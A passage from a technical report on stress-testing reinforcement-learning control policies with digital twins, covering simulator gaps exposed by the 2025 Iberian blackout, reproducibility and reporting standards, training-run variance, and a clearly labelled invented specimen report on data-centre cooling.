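A policy trained without the missing mechanisms could also learn the wrong response. Reconnecting lines, reducing exports and shedding load usually relieve the grid in an overload simulator, but in Spain all three raised the voltage. RL2Grid could not penalise a policy for raising the voltage, because its failure rules include no upper limit on it.

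A simulator has to calculate voltage where the protection measures it, so adding a simple voltage check would not have been enough. When the Granada transformer tripped, the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, below the 420 kV limit that most of Europe uses. But its protection measured the 220 kV side, where the voltage was higher relative to its normal level.

A stress test can also miss a failure because of its pass criterion. An extract from the panel's report, reposted as *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), states that voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its reference level for 16 seconds. Europe's incident classification scale counts an overvoltage only after 30 seconds. A stress test with the same criterion would have recorded no voltage violation in Spain, even though high voltage was disconnecting power plants.

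ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls the event the first of its kind on the European power system, but such blackouts may not remain rare. Balkan Green Energy News reports that another ENTSO-E panel has since attributed a blackout in North Macedonia to overvoltage.

### Comparing the sizes of simulated and real blackouts

Complete records of real cascades are rare, so researchers can seldom check a simulator against a particular one. Dai, Preece and Panteli (2022), in *Benefits and Challenges of Dynamic Modelling of Cascading Failures in Power Systems*, add that nobody knows whether tuning a simulator to past blackouts makes it a better guide to other blackouts. Researchers can instead simulate many cascades and compare their statistics with those of past cascades.

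The usual comparison is between curves of

S(x) = share of cascades that lose more than x megawatts of demand

Historical blackout sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that very large blackouts are more common than a bell curve would suggest. A simulator should produce a similar tail.

In *Load Oscillating Attacks of Smart Grids*, Alanazi, Kim and Cotilla-Sanchez (2021) used this check on COSMIC, a simulator that includes the dynamics of generators and their protection. They simulated 1,200 pairs of outages on a small test grid and compared the curve of blackout sizes with historical data and with results from four other cascade models on the same grid. Because the historical blackouts happened on real grids, the shape of the curve is more informative than the absolute sizes.

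Dai and colleagues show in more detail how two models can disagree. They simulated 1,000 pairs of outages on a synthetic grid with 200 nodes, using a dynamic model that follows changes over time and a static model that jumps from one settled state to the next. But in both models, each round of line failures tended to be larger relative to the previous round until about the sixth, and historical cascades also accelerate early.

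However, the static model produced longer cascades than the dynamic model because it disconnects every overloaded line at once. In the dynamic model, the most heavily overloaded lines trip first, and load shedding or changes in generation may then relieve the others. The static model also underestimated small losses of demand because it misses brief frequency disturbances that cause some customers to lose power. Both models reproduced the historical acceleration, but neither included the overvoltage mechanism behind the Iberian blackout.

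A simulation that matches large blackouts well can still have errors elsewhere. When Dai and colleagues lengthened the dynamic model's time step from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, the average loss across all scenarios fell from 47.4 to 39.5 MW because the simulation skipped some events. The average for the worst 5% of scenarios fell only from 418 to 414 MW. The estimated average loss also depends on the number of runs, and on a grid with 2,000 nodes it was still rising after 2,000 simulations.

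### Why matching sizes do not validate an intervention

Two simulators can produce blackouts of the same sizes from different causes. Suppose each simulates 100 disturbances, of which 90 cause blackouts of 100 MW and ten cause blackouts of 5,000 MW. The large blackouts come from overloaded lines in one simulator and from high voltage in the other.

Now suppose a policy sheds an extra 200 MW in every disturbance. In the overload simulator, this prevents all ten large blackouts, so every disturbance loses 300 MW. In the voltage simulator, the ten large blackouts still happen, and the extra shedding turns ten small disturbances into large ones. The average loss is then

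(80 × 300 + 20 × 5,000) ÷ 100 = 1,240 MW

The same policy roughly halves the average loss in one simulator and doubles it in the other, although the historical record gave no way to tell the simulators apart beforehand. Cornish and colleagues identified a similar problem with logs, which do not necessarily show what would have happened under different actions. Historical blackout sizes also reflect whatever operators and automatic defences did at the time.

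Engineers need records of interventions to test whether a simulator predicts their effects, and operators intervene often on difficult days. On the morning of the Iberian blackout, they carried out more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage, according to EPRI. Engineers could simulate each action from the state recorded just before it and compare the predicted voltage change with the measured one. Other conditions were changing at the same time, so a single comparison would be noisy. But if a twin repeatedly predicted too small a voltage rise after operators reconnected a line, the comparisons would have revealed a relevant error before the first plant tripped.

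## How to report a stress test so that others can repeat it

To rerun a stress test, an outside engineer needs the same version of the twin, the same starting states and faults, and the same policy. Published studies often leave out at least one of these.

### What surveys of twin studies find

*AI Simulation by Digital Twins* (Liu and David, 2025) reviewed 22 studies that used digital twins to develop AI systems, 18 of them with reinforcement learning. The review scored how clearly each study described its methods. Descriptions of AI methods scored 90.9% on average, but descriptions of simulation methods scored only 45.5%. Typical reporting is probably worse, because the review had already excluded 16 candidate studies with low overall scores.

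Nineteen of the 22 studies had two-way links to a real system. Seven of those 19 never updated the simulator with new data, so their simulators do not meet this report's definition of a digital twin.

Reviews give very different counts of studies that mention validation. Tudor, Shargo and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of human digital twins in healthcare applications*, found that 18 of 149 studies met the National Academies' definition of a twin and only two explicitly mentioned "verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification". *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a review of 120 drug-development studies, found terms related to validation in all of them, but adds that rigour varied considerably. Neither count measures rigour, because a study can validate its model without using the phrase quoted above, or discuss validation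 without doing much of it.

*Systems of Twinned Systems* (2025) covers 80 studies of twins that work together. In 72 of them, the researchers tested their twins through prototypes, simulations, laboratory experiments or similar checks. Only one of the 80 systems had reached operational use.

Code and data are often missing too. *In silico clinical trials in drug development* (2025) reports that 23.7% of articles on simulated drug trials, a neighbouring field, used open-source models and 19.7% published the data their models generated. In *Toward Reproducibility of Digital Twin Research* (2024), Barbie and Hasselbring note that reusable source code is also scarce in twin studies. They published all the code for a twin of a small robot car, with files that set up the software needed to run it.

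### Eight attempts to reproduce published simulations

Publishing the code may not be enough for others to repeat a study. In *On the reproducibility of discrete-event simulation studies in health research*, Heather, Monks and colleagues (2025) tried to regenerate the results of eight healthcare simulations with public code, allowing up to 40 hours of work on each. They fully reproduced four. For the other four, they reproduced between 12.5% and 94.1% of the results after 18 to 28 hours of work.

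| Problem | Studies affected |
|---|---|
| Code for scenarios missing | 6 of the 7 with scenarios |
| Code did not produce all the reported outputs | 5 of 8 |
| Parameters in the code differed from those in the article | 4 of 8 |
| No random seed | 3 of 8 |

The missing scenarios are the most worrying problem for stress tests, because authors often shared only the base case and a stress test consists mainly of the other cases. Without a random seed, Heather and colleagues could not tell whether a different result came from chance or from an error in the code.

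Following a reporting checklist did not guarantee that a study could be reproduced. The four fully reproduced studies met an average of 74.5% of the applicable items in one reporting guideline, and the other four met 73.5%. Eight studies are too few to rule out a benefit, but a few items, such as complete parameters, clearly mattered more than the total score.

### What the standards require

The National Academies found a lack of standards for reporting verification, validation and uncertainty. Several existing standards cover parts of the problem.

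Under V&V 40, a medical device standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) now called VVUQ 40, a model's credibility should match how heavily a decision relies on it and how serious a wrong decision would be (summarised in ASME, 2026). A twin that helps engineers choose policies for a closely supervised trial therefore needs less evidence than one that provides the only grounds for removing the operators' override. NAFEMS, an engineering simulation association, recommends setting credibility requirements before running the simulation. If the team cannot meet them, slides on the standard hosted by NIBIB, a US biomedical research institute, suggest redefining the model's intended use.

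The STRESS guidelines list the details that others need to rebuild a simulation. Heather and colleagues used the version for discrete-event simulations, which represent a system as a series of events, such as patients arriving and leaving. This version covers the input parameters for every scenario, the starting conditions, random sampling, software versions and run time.

ASHRAE Guideline 14, from the American society of heating and cooling engineers, limits two kinds of calibration error. Apart from a small correction for the number of fitted parameters, they are

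bias = Σ(predicted − measured) ÷ (n × average measured value)

CV-RMSE = √(Σ(predicted − measured)² ÷ n) ÷ average measured value

where n is the number of readings. For hourly data, the usual limits are 10% in either direction for bias and 30% for CV-RMSE. The errors that Jadhav and Liu reported for their Frontier model were CV-RMSEs.

A low CV-RMSE can hide large errors on the hottest days. Suppose a twin is wrong by 5 °C in the hottest 1% of readings and by 0.3 °C in the rest, and the average temperature is 30 °C. Its CV-RMSE is only 1.9%. Percentages are also a poor way to express temperature errors, because an error of 0.8 °C at 30 °C is 2.7% on the Celsius scale but 0.3% in kelvin.

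A stress-test report should also list which records were excluded. Jadhav and Liu removed maintenance shutdowns, sensor anomalies and physically inconsistent readings, leaving about 10% fewer records than a full year of ten-minute readings would contain. That is sensible for calibrating normal operation, but a stress tester may need some of the removed records.

The Functional Mock-up Interface is a standard for sharing models between programs. LC-Opt uses models packaged in this format, called functional mock-up units. Each unit contains a list of the model's variables and usually compiled code, so others can run the model without seeing its equations. The format does not guarantee that the model is accurate.

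### Gaps for learned policies

The aims of these standards sometimes conflict. STRESS favours full disclosure, while the Functional Mock-up Interface lets a company keep its equations secret. V&V 40 ties the evidence to one defined use of a model, but a twin and its uses keep changing. ASME's guide VVUQ 50.1 partly addresses this by covering a model's whole life, including maintenance and retirement. Guideline 14 measures a model's fit to recorded data, which usually contain few emergencies.

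None of these standards covers how a policy was trained. Two teams using the same twin and scenarios could still get different policies because they trained with different random seeds.

Learned control of mobile phone networks still has no widely adopted benchmark. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers in this field report results from several random seeds with confidence intervals, the full training configuration, and results under stressed conditions such as congestion, equipment failures and delayed measurements. It also recommends using as baselines a rule-based controller, an optimiser that does not use reinforcement learning where feasible, and standard learned policies with documented settings.

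### What a full report contains

The table combines these recommendations with the problems described in earlier sections.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Decision | What the test will decide, and the consequences of a wrong decision |
| Twin | Version, date of the last data update, software versions, calibration period and range, and any excluded records |
| Validated uses | Which predictions the team compared with real data, under what conditions, and how large the errors were |
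| Policy | Inputs, actions, control interval, reward, discount factor, and any fallback controller active during the test |
| Training | Number of runs and steps, and the weather, loads and faults the policy encountered |
| Tuning | Number of settings tried for each controller, including the baselines |
| Baselines | The existing controller and at least one well-tuned alternative that does not learn |
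| Scenarios | Files with starting states, outside inputs, seeds, and the size, start and end of each fault |
| Pass criteria | The limits, and the date on which the team fixed them |
| Results | Failure rates, worst outcomes and confidence intervals at each stress level, plus the number of runs that crashed |

Calling a model "validated" is too vague. *Healthcare Digital Twins Across Scales* distinguishes tests on the development data from tests at another site or in a later period. For a twin of one plant, a test in a later period is usually the most relevant because it can reveal drift.

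The timing of a fault can decide the result. A chiller failure that overheats the room at 3 p.m. may be harmless at 3 a.m. Sriram and colleagues describe a timed command to cut a fibre link. To repeat a run that uses such a command, a tester needs to know, along with the command itself, when the link came back, the state of the network beforehand and the random seed.

The training history shows whether a test contains anything new to the policy. A policy trained on hundreds of one-hour chiller failures should do well on another, but that result is weak evidence of how it would respond to a frozen sensor. The tuning budget helps readers judge whether the comparison is fair. If developers try 500 settings for a neural network and leave the baseline at its defaults, part of the network's advantage may come from the extra tuning.

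### Why several training runs are needed

Testing one trained network on thousands of scenarios gives a precise estimate for that network. It doesn't show how well the training method works, because another training run could produce a much better or worse network. If each trained network faces its own random scenarios, the standard error of the method's average score is

standard error = √(T²/k + S²/(km))

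where k is the number of training runs, m the number of test runs for each network, T the standard deviation between trained networks, and S the standard deviation between test runs of one network.

Suppose T is 4 points and S is 10 points. Testing one network in 1,000 runs gives a standard error of 4.0 points, almost all of it from training. Testing ten networks in 100 runs each takes the same number of runs but gives a standard error of 1.3 points. A team with only one network cannot estimate T, so its confidence interval would be far too narrow for a claim about the method.

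The average can also hide a few bad networks. Suppose eight of ten networks let the room overheat in 1% of scenarios and two do so in 40%. The average is 8.8%, but no network has a rate near that. A team that trained only once would have an 80% chance of getting a good network and might conclude that the method is reliable. Even if all ten networks passed, the 95% confidence limit would still allow as many as 26% of future training runs to produce a failing network.

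An operator installs only one network, so an average over ten training runs is not enough. The report should also give the range across runs, which matters whenever engineers retrain, and a separate result for the network they plan to install. The team should choose that network before the final test, because if it picks the one that scores best in that test, luck will inflate the score.

### A specimen report

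The following report is for an invented cooling benchmark, and all the figures are made up.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the policy may set the chilled water temperature in Hall 3, with operators able to override it |
| Twin | Version 4.2, frozen on 1 June 2026 and archived with its software |
| Calibration range | Ten-minute records from June 2025 to May 2026; outdoor temperature −4 to 33 °C; computing load 30% to 85%; no chiller failures; 4% of records excluded and listed in a file |
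| Validated use | Peak rack temperature, within 0.8 °C in eight held-out weeks and six staged pump slowdowns |
| Not validated | Chiller failures; outdoor temperatures above 33 °C |
| Policy | Ten training runs of two million steps; the network with the best tuning score selected before the test; no fallback controller active |
| Training conditions | Failures of one chiller for up to 30 minutes; no sensor faults |
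| Baselines | The hall's current rules, and a planner that uses a simplified model of the hall |
| Tuning | 40 settings for each controller, on separate scenarios |
| Scenarios | 200 simulated days at each stress level, seeds 1 to 600, with all controllers facing the same days |
| Normal level | Recorded weather and load |
| Outage level | One chiller stops for 60 minutes, starting at a random time between 12:00 and 16:00 |
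| Compound level | The same outage on a day 4 °C hotter, with one rack sensor frozen from ten minutes before it |
| Pass criteria, fixed on 15 May 2026 | A breach is any rack above 32 °C for more than five minutes. The upper end of the 95% interval for the breach rate must be at most 4% (normal), 12% (outage) and 25% (compound) |

The results show breach rates with 95% intervals in brackets. No simulation crashed.

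| Result | Normal | Outage | Compound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 0% (0–1.9%) | 3.0% (1.4–6.4%) | 29.0% (23.2–35.6%) |
| Current rules | 1.0% (0.3–3.6%) | 6.0% (3.5–10.2%) | 18.0% (13.3–23.9%) |
| Planner | 0.5% (0.1–2.8%) | 4.0% (2.0–7.7%) | 15.0% (10.7–20.6%) |
| Range across the ten learned networks | 0–1.0% | 2.0–8.5% | 22.0–41.5% |
| Average peak on the worst 5% of days, learned policy | 30.9 °C | 33.0 °C | 39.4 °C |
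| Average peak on the worst 5% of days, current rules | 31.6 °C | 33.6 °C | 36.1 °C |

The learned policy fails at the compound level, where all ten networks breached the limit more often than the current rules did. The problem therefore lies in the training method or its scenarios, not in an unlucky training run. A sensible next step would be to add sensor faults to the training and retest on new scenarios.

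The intervals cover only the variation between simulated days, not errors in the twin, which nobody has validated for chiller failures. The passes at the outage level are therefore provisional for all three controllers.

### How one score can reverse the ranking

If the team had to reduce the specimen's results to one breach rate for each controller, it could weight the stress levels equally or by how often they occur, say on 90%, 9% and 1% of days.

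| Controller | Weighted by frequency | Weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 0.56% | 10.7% |
| Planner | 0.96% | 6.5% |
| Current rules | 1.62% | 8.3% |

The learned policy ranks first by one score and last by the other. Frequency weights work for predicting the number of breaches in a year, but the rare days on which the learned policy lets racks approach 40 °C then have almost no effect on the score. Tiny differences on normal days have a large effect. More than half of the current rules' score comes from two breaches in 200 normal runs, which could easily be chance.

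The same problem arises when researchers combine energy, temperature and other measures into one reward. Lu and colleagues warn that different weights can change both the policy and the conclusions of an experiment. They recommend reporting each measure separately, even if the policy was trained on one score.

### Confidential plants

Operators have good reasons not to publish a twin. An attacker could use a detailed model of a grid to find which lines to disable. *DTScribe* (Fiter, Portocarrero and Oakes, 2026) notes that a twin's documents often contain sensitive or proprietary data that companies cannot send to cloud services. The National Academies also describe privacy, data ownership and liability as unresolved problems.

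Openness lets outsiders find errors. Because Pathak and colleagues published the equations of DataCenterGym, a reader can see that a past hot spell would affect the printed cooling controller indefinitely. The National Academies also credit the open exchange of data and models with faster progress in Earth system science. Promising to share code later is a poor substitute for publishing it. Heather and colleagues cite a study in which researchers emailed authors who had offered their simulation code on request, and fewer than 1% replied.

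A company can publish a description of its digital twin without publishing the model itself. *DTInsight* (2025) uses a framework of 21 characteristics, including the twin's time scale, fidelity, validity and security. DTScribe uses language models, which can run on a company's own computers, to draft such descriptions from existing documents. A description helps readers judge what a test covered, but it isn't enough to rerun the test.

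A compiled functional mock-up unit lets others rerun the test without seeing the equations, though someone who runs it often enough may be able to work out the plant's limits. The operator can instead keep the twin and run policies that outsiders submit. Outsiders can then compare policies but cannot inspect the model for mistakes.

For critical infrastructure, the best compromise is probably to publish the full test on an invented plant of similar design and have an independent team repeat it on the confidential twin. Other researchers can then look for errors in the method, while the independent team checks whether the result holds for the real plant's model. Keeping the plant confidential doesn't justify withholding the pass criteria, the number of training runs or the tuning budget.

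### Frozen benchmarks and updating twins

Researchers who want to compare policies over several years need a benchmark that stays the same. In one of the studies that Heather and colleagues examined, the code had changed after publication, and it was unclear which version had produced the results. An operator, however, needs a twin that is updated as the plant changes, because a twin last updated in June may not represent a plant that added servers in September.

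Rerunning the old policy and the baselines after every update to the twin separates the effect of a new policy from the effect of the update. Suppose an old policy breached the limit in 3% of scenarios on version 4.2 of a twin, and a new policy does so in 2% on version 5.0. If the old policy breaches the limit in only 1% of scenarios on version 5.0, the new policy is worse, and the drop from 3% to 2% came from the change in the twin.

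Keeping every released version can meet both needs. Researchers can compare methods on a frozen version, while the operator bases decisions about the plant on the latest one. Lu and colleagues describe a proposal to version the data, simulator settings, trained models and code together, so that engineers can trace each result to the combination that produced it. Fiter and colleagues' tools can regenerate a twin's description when its design changes, but someone still has to rerun the stress test.

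An archive has to include the software as well as the model. Heather and colleagues could recreate old software environments for Python but not for R, and one study's web application disappeared when its hosting site closed.

### Held-out scenarios

Others can repeat a test only if they have its scenarios, but once the scenarios are public, developers can tune their policies to them, even unintentionally. Suppose 100 policies each have a true breach rate of 3%, and each faces 200 random scenarios. If the results are independent, there is about an 80% chance that at least one policy will have no more than one breach, an apparent rate of 0.5% or less. A developer who tries 100 versions and publishes the best is therefore likely to report a safety improvement that does not exist.

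Researchers usually divide the scenarios into three sets, for training, tuning and the final test. A final test that changes only the random seeds is weak, because the policy may already have seen the same kinds of weather and faults many times. Holding out a whole summer, or every scenario with a frozen sensor, gives better evidence of how the policy performs in unfamiliar conditions.

The organisers can keep the final scenarios secret during a round of testing, limit the number of submissions and publish the scenario files afterwards. The next round then needs new scenarios. If the organisers publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the files at the start, anyone can later confirm that the scenarios did not change.

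Held-out scenarios cannot reveal that a policy exploits an error in the twin, because the same error affects all of them. To detect this, testers need a second simulator that shares as little code and calibration data as possible with the first. Singh's separate physics simulation served this purpose for his walking policies.
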